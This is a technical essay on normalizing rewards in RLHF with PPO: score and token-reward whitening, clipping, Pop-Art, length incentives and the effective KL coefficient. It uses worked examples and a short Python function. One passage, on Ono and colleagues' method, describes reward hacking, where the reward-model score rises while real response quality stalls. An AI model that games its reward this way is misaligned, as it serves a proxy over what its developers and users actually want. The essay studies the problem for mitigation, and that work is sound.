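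The function adds 1e-8 to the variance so that a batch of identical scores whitens to zeros instead of making the code divide zero by zero. Whitening still magnifies tiny differences. If the scores in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.001, their variance is a hundred times the constant, and whitening stretches them to a standard deviation of about 1. A larger constant, such as 0.1 added to the standard deviation, would keep such differences small but would also shrink ordinary ones slightly. If a batch has only one value, the sample variance formula divides by zero, so verl stops with an error message that recommends a larger minibatch.

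### Noise from the batch size

The error formulas for a frozen gain and bias also hold for a batch of B responses, so the standard error of the batch mean is s/√B. But a developer who freezes the constants can estimate them once from a thousand responses, while score whitening estimates them from only the responses in the current batch.

The last column of this table uses the starting policy of the running example. A raw score of 2.5 is above the average of 2.0 and should earn a positive reward, but the reward comes out negative if the other responses in the batch happen to be good.

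| Responses in the batch | Error in the mean | Error in the standard deviation | Chance that a raw score of 2.5 becomes negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35s | 25% | 20% |
| 64 | 0.13s | 9% | 0.7% |
| 512 | 0.04s | 3% | negligible |

At Ziegler and colleagues' batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, the noise is small. With batches of eight, which a developer might get by whitening separately on each of several GPUs, one in five such responses would get a reward with the wrong sign. These errors differ from batch to batch and partly cancel over a long run, whereas an error in a frozen constant persists. But they make rewards harder for the value function to predict, because identical responses receive different rewards depending on the rest of the batch, which isn't part of the value function's input.

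Whitening token rewards is no less noisy than whitening scores, even though a batch from the style tasks has 24,576 token rewards and only 1,024 scores. The scores account for nearly all of the variance, so the error in the standard deviation is about 2%, as it would be for 1,024 numbers.

*ppo norm* argues that a developer could get the effect of either procedure by adjusting other settings. It makes an exception for this noise, because the argument assumes one fixed multiplier and offset, while whitening computes new ones for every batch. To reduce the noise, it suggests using batches large enough that their statistics are close to those of the whole population.

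Running statistics are another remedy. According to *DeepRLHacks*, Schulman advised standardizing with all the data since the start of training, not just recent data. An average over all the data changes more and more slowly, while rescaling by recent data changes the problem in a way the optimizer doesn't account for, and performance can collapse. The notes give this explanation for an agent's observations, but under a heading that also covers rewards.

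Normalizing with running statistics over all scores so far would be a compromise between freezing the constants at the start and whitening every batch. Suppose the mean raw score rises steadily from 2.0 to 6.8 while the standard deviation falls steadily from 1.6 to 0.8. By the end, the scores from the whole run have mean 4.4 and standard deviation 1.85. An average response from the improved policy would then get a normalized score of 1.3, compared with 3.0 under the frozen constants and 0 under score whitening.

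### What one outlier does to a batch

Whitening discards the absolute size of differences between scores. In a batch of two, the whitened scores are always +1 and −1, whether the raw scores differ by 0.1 or by 10.

In larger batches the same property limits how far one response can stand out. Whitened scores sum to 0, and their squares sum to B. If one response has the whitened score a, the other B − 1 scores must sum to −a. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, at −a/(B − 1) each, which makes that part of the sum a²/(B − 1). So

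a² + a²/(B − 1) ≤ B, which gives a ≤ √(B − 1).

In a batch of B = 8 responses, a whitened reward can be at most 2.65, and if one response reaches that limit, the other seven are each at −0.38. For B = 512, the limit is 22.6, and the others are each at −0.04.

Real batches come close to this limit when a reward model badly overrates one response. In a batch of eight, for example, seven ordinary responses might have raw scores from 0.8 to 3.2 in steps of 0.4, while the reward model mistakenly scores the eighth at 30. Whitening the seven alone would give them rewards from −1.5 to +1.5. With the eighth included, the batch mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 9.3, so the overrated response gets +2.64 and the other seven fall between −0.51 and −0.25. Even the best of the seven now has a negative reward, and the policy can learn very little from the differences between them.

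With the running example's fixed gain and bias, the seven ordinary responses would score between −0.75 and +0.75, and the faulty one would score 17.5. That is not clearly better, because advantage whitening later in the same step compresses the differences between the ordinary responses in much the same way.

Clipping extreme rewards helps only if it comes before the whitening, because otherwise outliers have already inflated the standard deviation. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard PPO code usually clips rewards to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. In a batch of B scores, no whitened score can exceed √(B − 1) in absolute value, so clipping whitened scores at 5 has no effect in a batch of 26 or fewer, and clipping them at 10 has no effect in a batch of 101 or fewer.

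Applying a fixed gain and bias first is useful here because the clipping limit then corresponds to the same raw score in every batch. In the example, a normalized score of 5 corresponds to a raw score of 10. Clipping the faulty response to that score gives the batch a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.75. After whitening, the seven ordinary responses cover a range of 0.87, compared with 0.26 without clipping, and the best of them is just above zero.

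## How rewards drift and change sign as the policy improves

In the running example, a response with a raw score of 6.0 is exceptional early in the run and below average late in it. Only about one in 160 of the starting policy's responses reaches 6.0, while 84% of the improved policy's responses do better. The text and the reward model are the same in both cases, but the reward can differ:

| | Reward early in the run | Reward late in the run | Late responses with a positive reward | Late advantage after advantage whitening |
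|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain and bias | +2.5 | +2.5 | nearly all | −1.0 |
| Score whitening | +2.5 | −1.0 | about half | −1.0 |

The last column assumes that the value function correctly predicts the current average reward. With the fixed constants, that average is 3.0, so the response's advantage is 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5. Advantage whitening divides this by the standard deviation of 0.5, which gives −1.0. With score whitening, the reward is already −1.0. Ignoring the KL penalty, both methods make the response less likely by the same amount.

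The two methods have different effects when the value function is wrong, when the code clips or replaces scores, and when the spread of scores becomes very small. The sign change in the table is unrelated to the coding bug that Ziegler and colleagues reported, which reversed the sign of the reward itself.

### Fixed constants and a rising average

Rewards can drift about as much in practice as in the running example, where the mean rises by 4.8 points and the spread halves. Hugging Face published a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries of four Reddit posts from before and after PPO, with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The earlier summaries scored −3.4, −4.0, 1.7 and 0.2, and the later ones 2.9, 1.3, 3.7 and 4.8. The mean rose by 4.6 points and the standard deviation fell from 2.4 to 1.3, though four posts are too few for a precise estimate.

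With the fixed constants, a reward of zero ends up six standard deviations below the improved policy's average. Without a baseline, the algorithm would make practically every sampled response more likely. It would reinforce a poor response scoring 2.0 half as strongly as an excellent one scoring 4.0, instead of making the poor response less likely.

The expected update would be the same, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change it. But training follows individual samples, and the signs of their rewards can affect where it ends up. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) isolated this effect in problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions. In one problem, the three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The paper compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimizes the variance of the updates, so both were equally noisy. With the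 higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the lower one, the agent quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the 0.7 action.

A low baseline has this effect because it reinforces most sampled actions, good or bad, so the agent samples them more often and reinforces them again. In a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) discusses the possibility that preventing this behaviour matters more than reducing variance.

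These results only partly apply to RLHF. In Chung and colleagues' examples, the policy got stuck when trained with the natural policy gradient, which makes very large updates when the agent samples an unlikely action. They proved a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient. RLHF also has a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from settling on a few responses.

Without a baseline to subtract the mean score of 3.0, a normalized score of 3.5 acts as a centred score of 0.5 plus a constant 3.0. The constant adds 3.0 × ∇log π(y|x) to the update, which is three times the supervised gradient for imitating the response. On average, this imitation changes the policy only when the samples come from an older policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline below the mean reward adds this imitation term. According to *Anatomy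 of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), the lower baseline also weakens the push away from poor responses.

After the first pass over a batch, PPO is training on samples from a slightly older policy. It corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, so the imitation term matters more for simpler algorithms that lack this correction.

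PPO also uses a value function as its baseline, which causes trouble only when its predictions lag behind the scores. Suppose it predicts 2.0 when the average score is 3.0. The score minus the prediction then has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 98% of responses have positive advantages.

Whether the value function lags that far depends on how fast the rewards rise. If the value function closes a fixed fraction of the gap on every batch, the lag settles at the rise per batch divided by that fraction. A rise of 3.0 spread evenly over the 3,900 batches of a 2019 summarization run is about 0.0008 per batch. A value function that closes only 1% of the gap on each batch would then lag by 0.08. If the whole rise happened in the first 300 batches, the lag would be close to 1.0.

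A large error is therefore most likely early in a run. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) trained the value function alone for 30 steps before the first policy update. This warm-up removes the initial error but not any lag that develops later.

Advantage whitening restores the balance between positive and negative advantages only on average over the tokens. In a 24-token response, the lag of 1.0 adds 1.0 to the last token's advantage, 0.31 to the first token's, and 0.59 on average. After the code subtracts this average, about 79% of last tokens have positive advantages, compared with 3% of first tokens. When all responses have the same length, the remaining offsets cancel in expectation, but they add noise to each update.

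Clipping becomes a problem if the average rises far enough. With the fixed constants, a limit of 5 corresponds to a raw score of 10. That is four standard deviations above the improved policy's average, so the limit has almost no effect yet. If training continued until the mean raw score reached 10, half the responses would receive exactly 5, whether their raw score was 10.1 or 12, and only the KL penalty would differ among them. A limit of 3 would already clip half of the improved policy's batch. With score whitening, a limit of 5 stays five standard deviations above the batch average, so the corresponding raw score rises from 10 to 10.8 as the policy improves.

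Clipping rewards can change what an agent learns. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) studied video games in which earlier researchers had clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, this made eating a ghost worth no more than eating a pellet. An agent trained without clipping learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. But in Time Pilot, the clipped agent played more safely and earned more points in the long run. A ceiling on reward-model scores could similarly help if the highest scores were mostly mistakes.

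### Score whitening and a constant average

With score whitening, about half of every batch has a negative reward, however good the responses are. The response with a raw score of 6.0 outscores more than 99% of the starting policy's output, but late in the run its reward is negative. A negative reward moves the policy in the right direction here, because making a below-average response more likely would tend to lower the average.

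Negative rewards are riskier when the samples come from an older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems. As the samples became older, the plain policy gradient substantially reduced test accuracy and PPO stopped improving. The paper attributes this to negatively rewarded samples. One likely reason is that training can keep lowering a response's probability, and the probability it removes may go to responses the reward model has never scored. The same risk exists with a fixed gain and bias, since an accurate baseline also gives about half the batch negative advantages.

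A problem more specific to score whitening arises when the spread of scores becomes very small. Suppose the raw scores in a late batch have a standard deviation of 0.05. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer a response that scores 0.05 higher only 51% of the time. Whitening turns that difference into a full reward point, which corresponded to an 83% preference at the start of the run.

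Much of such a small spread may be error in the reward model. If error accounts for 80% of the variance and everything is roughly normally distributed, about 35% of the whitened scores have the wrong sign, so a better-than-average response gets a negative reward or a worse-than-average one gets a positive reward. The same amount of error would give the wrong sign to only about 1% of the starting policy's responses, because their scores are much more spread out.

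With the fixed constants, a difference of 0.05 raw points is only 0.03 normalized points. Advantage whitening may enlarge this difference later, but it also enlarges the KL penalties, so the score differences have less influence on the update.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed a training method around wrong signs. They assume that wrong signs are a frequent cause of reward hacking, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. For each response they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of the advantage A:

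Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the list of numbers by which the reward model represents the response internally, and h̄ is the average of these lists over all sampled responses to the same prompt. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the correction, so responses with easily reversed signs count for less. In tests on summarization and instruction following, a separate reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The method had the highest win rate in most settings.

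Dividing a batch by its standard deviation changes no signs, so whitening doesn't cause these errors, but it does give full-sized rewards to a batch whose signs have become unreliable. Developers can limit this by setting a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.4, scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 end up with a standard deviation of 0.125 instead of 1.

Score whitening also removes the absolute level of the reward. If the policy suddenly deteriorated and its mean raw score fell from 6.8 to 1.0 with the same spread, the whitened scores would look the same. With the fixed constants, the mean would fall from 3.0 to −0.6. A value function that still predicted 3.0 would make nearly all advantages negative, but advantage whitening would remove most of this effect from the policy update, so score whitening mainly makes the reward level harder to monitor.

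Human ratings can similarly lose their absolute level. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, and found that the ratings drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the policy's changing output.

### Value targets that change units

Score whitening also changes what the value function has to predict. For a nearly finished response that will get a raw score of 6.0, the correct prediction with the fixed constants is 2.5 throughout the run. With score whitening, the correct prediction falls from 2.5 at first to −1.0 late in the run, so the value function has to unlearn the earlier one. However, it doesn't have to track a rising average, as it does with the fixed constants.

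Over 3,900 batches, drift moves the mean reward by about 0.001 standard deviations per batch, much less than the sampling noise of about 0.04 in a batch of 512. A value function that learns at a reasonable speed should be able to keep up.

Changing units cause more difficulty when developers want to use the value function after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to guide a search for better responses, which involves adding its predictions to rewards. If the rewards used a fixed gain and bias, developers who know the two constants can put the predictions and the rewards on the same scale. Token-reward whitening multiplies the rewards by a different factor in every batch, so the predictions have no known unit. Liu and colleagues turned off this whitening when they trained a model for their sentiment task.

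Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art for learning values whose scale changes. The value function keeps running estimates of its targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts normalized targets. Whenever the estimates change, the code also adjusts the value function's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay exactly the same. If the last layer computes w·h + c from the network's internal features h, the adjustment is

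w_new = (σ / σ_new) × w and c_new = (σ × c + μ − μ_new) / σ_new.

In the running example, μ goes from 2.0 to 6.8 and σ from 1.6 to 0.8, so w doubles and c becomes 2c − 6. A prediction of 2.5 becomes 2 × 2.5 − 6 = −1.0, the correct whitened value, without further training.

Adjusting the last layer is essential. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output numbers between 0 and 1,023, except that once every thousand samples the target was 65,535. Normalizing the targets without adjusting the last layer made learning faster, but every large target disturbed the predictions for the small ones. The full method, which includes the adjustment, had much lower errors. Score whitening with an ordinary value function resembles the version without the adjustment.

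For each new target Y, Pop-Art updates its estimate of the mean, μ, to (1 − η)μ + ηY, where η is a small step size. It updates its estimate of the mean squared target in the same way. These updates keep the absolute value of every normalized target at or below √((1 − η)/η), the same limit that applies to whitened scores in a batch of 1/η responses.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used η = 0.0003 for each stretch of play and found that this value needed no tuning. In RLHF, updating the estimates once per response with the same η would average over roughly the last 3,300 responses, or six to seven batches of 512.

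Two results suggest caution about Pop-Art. In *Observe and Look Further* (2018), an Atari agent did significantly worse with Pop-Art than with the paper's own method, possibly because the network made large updates before the running estimates had adapted. An RLHF developer can reduce this risk by measuring μ and σ on the starting policy's samples before training. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that the Adam optimizer already neutralized much of the difference in scale for agents with a single value output. RLHF value functions usually have a single output, so Pop-Art may help them less than it helps agents that learn many games at once.

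Pop-Art also works with a fixed gain and bias. The rewards then keep the same units throughout the run, while the value function internally predicts targets centred on their current average.

### Fixed penalties for malformed responses

A reward that developers set by hand, such as the 2019 code's −1 for a missing full stop, can become harsher or milder as the other scores drift. With fixed constants, −1 is one standard deviation below the starting policy's average but eight standard deviations below the improved policy's average. If the code inserts −1 after score whitening, it stays one standard deviation below the current policy's average, so late in the run an unfinished response receives the same reward as a complete response with a raw score of 6.0.

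The normalization method affects how much risk the policy can take and still raise its average reward. Suppose a writing habit raises the scores of finished responses by one standard deviation but leaves some responses unfinished, and unfinished responses get a reward of −1. For the starting policy, the habit raises the average reward under either method as long as fewer than half the responses are unfinished. For the improved policy with the fixed constants, the habit raises the reward for finished responses from 3.0 to 3.5, so the average rises only if fewer than 11% are unfinished. With score whitening, the threshold is still one half.

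The harsher penalty has a drawback too. If 5% of the improved policy's responses are malformed, their rewards of −1 raise the standard deviation of the batch from 0.5 to 1.0. Advantage whitening then makes the differences between well-formed responses half as large as they would otherwise be.

The penalty acts as a reward when a finished response would score below −1. With the fixed constants, the share of well-formed responses scoring below −1 falls from about 16% to almost nothing as the average score rises. Score whitening keeps it at about 16%. The policy can exploit this only where it can predict a low score, for example on prompts where nearly every answer scores badly.

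Such scores occur in Hugging Face's reproduction, which gave −1 to summaries with no end-of-text token and shifted the reward model's scores without rescaling them. Two of the four supervised summaries described above scored below −1. One scored −3.4, so omitting the token would have raised its reward by 2.4 points if training had used the same reward model. The PPO-trained model's summary of the same post scored 2.9, so omitting the token would have lowered its reward by 3.9 points. Hugging Face's final models did learn to end their summaries properly.

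Developers can avoid rewarding unfinished responses by scoring a sample from the starting policy and giving unfinished responses a constant score below the lowest that a well-formed response receives. If they whiten scores on each batch, they need to check the constant again during the run, because the whitened scores of weak responses depend on the rest of the batch.

### Signs in the training logs

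Most of these problems are easy to see if the code records the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores before any rescaling.

| Problem | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging value function | Mean of actual return minus predicted return | Stays well above zero |
| Clipping under drift | Share of scores at the limit | Rises while the mean reward levels off |
| Hidden reward level | Mean raw score | Moves while the mean whitened score stays at zero |
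| Enlarged noise | Standard deviation of raw scores | Falls to a few hundredths while the whitened value stays at 1 |
| Unlearned value predictions | Prediction error on a fixed set of texts, in raw-score units | Grows although the texts' raw scores are unchanged |
| Badly scaled penalty | Share of malformed responses, and mean score of the others | Both rise together |

Explained variance, a common measure of a value function's accuracy, can miss a lag because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change it. It is usually defined as 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return). The size of the value function's gradients is more informative. Zhou and colleagues show that the mean squared gradient at a given point in the text is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the variance of the returns. In the running example, this sum is 0.5² = 0.25 when predictions are accurate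 and 1.25 when they lag by 1.0, so the lag makes the typical gradient from a single response 2.2 times as large.

An average over completed responses alone can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on programming problems and excluded responses that exceeded the length limit from both policy and value-function training. The mean reward of completed responses rose, but the share of responses cut off at the limit approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Excluding these responses removed the direct incentive to finish within the limit. A penalty that is too mild could produce a similar pattern in the logs.

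Even an accurate reward curve can't show whether the responses are getting better. Two of Hugging Face's runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached higher rewards but moved unusually far from the starting policy, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. The policy had begun to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The KL divergence and the text itself were better warnings than the reward, because the raw scores would have suggested success and, with score whitening, the mean reward before the KL penalty would have been flat in these runs too.

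## How whitening token rewards changes response length

OpenAI's token-reward whitening adds a constant to every token's reward. The constant adds up to more in a longer response, so it affects response length even if the reward model has no preference about length.

### The offset on each token

Each token's reward becomes reward/s + c, with m and s again the mean and standard deviation of the batch's token rewards and

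c = m(1 − 1/s).

A response of L tokens whose rewards add up to R therefore receives a total of

R/s + cL.

The first term changes only the scale. The second adds a bonus for every token if c is positive, or a penalty if c is negative. Advantage whitening later removes the common scale, so we can multiply the total by s to make the offset easier to judge. This gives R + m(s − 1)L, so each extra token adds m(s − 1) in the units of the original scores.

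If every response in a batch has 30 tokens and we ignore the KL penalty, each response has 29 zero rewards followed by its score. For scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, m = μ/30 and s² = (μ² + σ²)/30 − m². With μ = 3 and σ = 1.7, for example, m = 0.1, s = 0.62 and c = 0.1 × (1 − 1.61) = −0.061. The last column shows how much a response would gain or lose by running to 40 tokens with the same score.

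| Mean score | Spread of scores | m | s | c | Ten extra tokens (raw points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.7 | −0.10 | 0.62 | +0.061 | +0.38 |
| +3 | 1.7 | +0.10 | 0.62 | −0.061 | −0.38 |
| +6 | 2.0 | +0.20 | 1.14 | +0.024 | +0.27 |

A loss of 0.38 raw points is large enough to matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would have to prefer the 40-token response to the 30-token one 59% of the time for the two to earn the same reward.

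### How the incentive changes during training

When the mean is positive, the offset penalizes length if s is below 1 and rewards it if s is above 1. When the mean is negative, these effects are reversed. For 30-token responses with a spread of 1.7, s reaches 1 when the mean score is about 5.3. If the mean score climbed from −3 to +6 during a run, the offset would reward length at first, penalize it once the mean passed zero, and reward it again above 5.3.

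With longer responses, that last change happens at a higher typical score, because s stays below 1 until the typical score is about √L, which is 5.5 for 30 tokens and 17 for 300. The penalty also grows relative to the score. With a mean score of 3 and a spread of 1.7, making a response a third longer subtracts 0.38 raw points if it started at 30 tokens and 0.80 if it started at 300.

While the mean score is positive, the offset pushes responses toward the length at which s equals 1. For scores with mean 3 and spread 1.7, that length is 11 tokens, and for mean 6 and spread 2 it is 39 tokens. These lengths depend only on the size of the scores, not on how long a good answer should be. The reward model and the KL penalty also affect length, so a real policy may settle at a different length.

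How the code treated the scores before token-reward whitening makes a large difference. In the running example, again with 30-token responses and no KL penalty, ten extra tokens have these values in raw points:

| Treatment of the scores | Starting policy | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.36 | +0.52 |
| Fixed gain and bias | 0 | −0.73 |
| Score whitening | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed gain and bias, the starting policy's mean score is zero, so the run begins with no length incentive. As the mean rises, a penalty for longer responses appears. By the end, ten extra tokens lower the reward by 0.73 points, nearly one standard deviation of the improved policy's scores. Developers who checked for a length effect only in the first few batches would miss it.

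Score whitening keeps the mean score at zero, so only the KL penalties can move m away from zero. Suppose the penalties total 0.5 whitened points per response, spread evenly over 30 tokens. Then m = −0.017 and s = 0.18, and the offset adds 0.14 points for ten extra tokens. At the average rate, KL penalties subtract 0.17 points for those tokens, so token-reward whitening cancels about four fifths of the KL penalty for writing more.

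### Fixed lengths and padding

The 2019 style tasks avoid the problem because every response has 24 tokens, so the term cL is the same for all of them. According to Hugging Face's description, the code cuts the text at the first full stop from token 16 onward before the reward model scores it. An early full stop therefore shortens the scored text, but there are still 24 token rewards, so the total penalty or bonus cL doesn't change.

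In summarization, the policy can produce shorter or longer responses. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction sampled 53 tokens, cut each summary at its end-of-text token and filled the remaining positions with padding. The size of the length incentive in such code depends on how it handles the padding after whitening.

An older Hugging Face PPO trainer sets the rewards at padding positions to zero and computes m and s from the real tokens alone. It then whitens every position without resetting the padding to zero, so each padding position gets a reward of (0 − m)/s + m. This equals c, the same offset that whitening adds to each real token. The trainer computes advantages from the last position backwards, so the offsets on right-side padding carry over into the advantages of the real tokens.

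Padding after the response accidentally weakens the length incentive. A shorter response gets fewer offsets from its own tokens but more from the padding that follows. With λ = 1 in the advantage calculation, every response to a prompt would receive the same total offset. The usual λ of 0.95 gives distant padding less weight, so the padding cancels only part of the difference. In a batch padded to 53 response tokens, with an accurate value function, it would cancel about 39% of the difference between ending after 30 tokens and ending after 40. Padding on the left cancels nothing, because the backward loop processes the response first.

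verl's advantage loop skips masked positions and carries its running totals past them unchanged. That function whitens only the advantages, but a developer who whitened the token rewards before calling it would get the full incentive. Two codebases can therefore use the same whitening function and the same settings and still reward length differently. Multiplying the whitened rewards by the mask once more makes the older trainer behave like verl, with the offset on real tokens only.

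### What happened to summaries

For Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction, researchers trained open Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, both with and without token-reward whitening. They used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two sets of models performed about equally well.

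The lower preference rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the writing. The win rate of the PPO-trained models rose with summary length, and the researchers suggested that GPT-3.5 may favour long summaries or that longer summaries may serve readers better. Human judges show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's original summarization project, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter models trained on feedback and the supervised ones.

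The offset would explain the shorter summaries if the mean score was moderately positive for most of training, which is plausible. On a scale where human-written summaries average zero, the four published PPO summaries averaged 3.2. At 30 tokens, a mean near 3 implies a penalty of about 0.04 raw points per token. But Hugging Face did not test this explanation, and four summaries are weak evidence about the mean over a whole run.

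Another possible explanation is that whitening slowed learning. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward in the three RLHF settings they studied. If the summarization models also raised their scores largely by writing more, anything that slowed training would leave their summaries shorter. Whitening could have slowed training by changing the scale of the value function's targets while the limit on how far its predictions could move per batch stayed at 0.2.

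A third set of runs could separate the two explanations by dividing the token rewards by s without applying the offset. If these runs produced summaries as long as those from the runs without whitening, the offset would be the likely cause.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which trains language models from demonstrations alone, provides more direct evidence that per-token rewards can change length. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded each token separately. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, whatever it contributed to the response, and the end-of-text token received no distinct reward. Response length grew out of control. The growth stopped when the researchers instead gave one reward for the whole sequence at the end-of-text token. Unlike a constant offset, the per-token rewards varied with the text, but they gave the policy the same incentive to keep writing.

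### Why the value function cannot absorb the offset

The short derivation that treats a fixed gain and bias as a change in the KL coefficient makes a parallel case against token-reward whitening. It concludes that the step is unnecessary because a well-trained value function can reproduce its effect. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whitening replaces each token reward r with wr + b, where w = 1/s and b is the offset c.
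2. The return from token t onward, G_t, becomes wG_t + b′, where b′ collects the offsets still to come.
3. If the value function's prediction V changes in the same way, to wV + b′, the b′ terms cancel and the advantage A becomes wA.
4. Advantage whitening removes the factor w, so the policy update is the same as before. A different coefficient on the value function's loss takes care of w there.

The difficulty is in the third step. For a response of T tokens and a discount factor γ, the derivation gives

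b′ = b × (1 − γ^(T−t+1)) / (1 − γ).

With the usual γ of 1, b′ is b times the number of tokens from t to the end. The value function would need that number to account for b′, but its only input is the text so far, which doesn't determine when the policy will stop. The derivation includes the caveat that b′ depends on position and the suggestion that the value function can roughly predict the remaining length.

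Rough prediction isn't enough, and neither is the best possible prediction. If N is the actual number of tokens from t to the end and N̂ is the predicted number, the advantage becomes

wA + c(N − N̂).

Suppose the policy is equally likely to end a summary now or to write ten more tokens, and the score would be the same either way. An accurate value function's estimate is based on the average of five more tokens. If c = −0.061 is added to each token's reward, ending now has an advantage of −0.061 × (0 − 5) = +0.30 and continuing has an advantage of −0.30, so the update makes ending more likely. Subtracting the value estimate removes the average offset, which was harmless, but leaves the difference between the two choices, and the policy learns from that difference.

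The baseline identity does not apply here because length depends on the response chosen. On average, whitening adds c times the gradient of the expected length to the update, and no baseline can cancel that term.

An untrained value function gives the policy a cruder signal in the same direction. Suppose its predictions don't account for the offset at all. With λ = 0.95 and c = −0.061, the offset then adds −0.96 to the advantage of the first token in a 30-token response and −0.06 to that of the end-of-text token, with an average of −0.61 over the response. Advantage whitening subtracts this average, which leaves +0.55 at the end-of-text token and −0.34 at the first token, so the policy learns to stop sooner.

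The equivalence holds when all responses have the same length, because b′ then depends only on position and the value function can learn it. It also holds for a fixed gain and bias, because the code adds the bias once per response, regardless of length.

### Removing the length incentive

Developers can avoid the offset by whitening only the final scores, before attaching each one to the last token of its response. Each response then receives one shift, whatever its length, and its other tokens receive only their KL penalties.

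If they want to rescale all the token rewards, they can divide by the standard deviation without subtracting a mean:

```python
def scale_token_rewards(rewards, mask):
    n = mask.sum()
    mean = (rewards * mask).sum() / n
    var = ((rewards - mean) ** 2 * mask).sum() / n
    return rewards * mask / torch.sqrt(var + 1e-8)
```

The function uses the mean only to compute the standard deviation s, so a reward of zero stays zero, at both real tokens and padding, and a response's total becomes R/s. s still depends on the average response length in the batch, because longer responses contain more zeros. If scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, increasing the average length from 30 to 53 tokens lowers s from 0.62 to 0.47 and makes all rewards about 32% larger. This changes the value function's targets but does not reward any single response for being longer or shorter.

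Centring the token rewards at zero makes the problem worse. A developer might do this after reading the reversed descriptions of the `shift_mean` flag. In original score units, centring subtracts m from every token's reward, whereas OpenAI's version subtracts (1 − s)m, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards. For 30-token responses whose scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.7, ten extra tokens then lower a response's total reward by 1.0 raw points instead of 0.38.

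Developers who want to control response length can add an explicit length penalty. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) adds a length-weighted penalty to the token rewards, with a parameter α that sets its strength, and tracks response length during training for different values of α. A developer can tune α to get the length they want, whereas c depends on the mean and spread of the scores and can change from a penalty to a bonus partway through a run.

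## Keeping the KL penalty in proportion to the reward

Advantage whitening removes the overall scale of the rewards but doesn't change the balance between the score and the KL penalty. A fixed gain on the scores keeps that balance constant during a run, while whitening the scores on every batch shifts it as their spread changes.

### The effective KL coefficient

For a response y to a prompt x, let D = log π(y|x) − log π_start(y|x), the sum of the per-token log-probability differences used in the KL penalty. D is measured in nats, so at D = 1 the current policy π is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the starting policy π_start to write y.

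Suppose that after all rescaling, a response with raw score r earns a × r − k × D, plus a constant. Dividing by a gives

r − (k/a) × D,

so k/a is the price of one nat in raw points. This is the effective KL coefficient, and it follows directly from the order of operations:

- With a fixed gain followed by the KL penalty, a = 1/σ₀ and k = β, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores. The coefficient is βσ₀.
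- With score whitening followed by the KL penalty, a = 1/s, where s is the current batch's standard deviation. The coefficient is βs.
- If the penalty goes in first and token-reward whitening follows, the code divides both by the same number and the ratio stays as it was. The per-token offset is a separate matter.

With β = 0.05, the running example gives these values in raw points per nat:

| Order of operations | Formula | Starting policy | Improved policy |
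|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, KL penalty, token-reward whitening | β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fixed gain, KL penalty | βσ₀ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Fixed gain, KL penalty, token-reward whitening | βσ₀ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Score whitening, KL penalty | βs | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Late in the run, the KL penalty is half as strong under score whitening as under the fixed gain, measured in raw reward points. Suppose one response scores 0.8 raw points higher than another but its D is 15 nats larger. With the fixed gain, the penalty is 0.08 points per nat, which subtracts 1.2 points for the extra distance, so training favours the lower-scoring response. With whitening, the penalty is 0.04 points per nat, which subtracts only 0.6, so training favours the higher-scoring one.

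Some code leaves the KL penalty out of the rewards and applies it in the policy's loss function instead. Advantage whitening then rescales the score but not the penalty. Even if the gain is frozen, the effective KL coefficient still varies, because it equals β times the standard deviation of the advantages in raw points.

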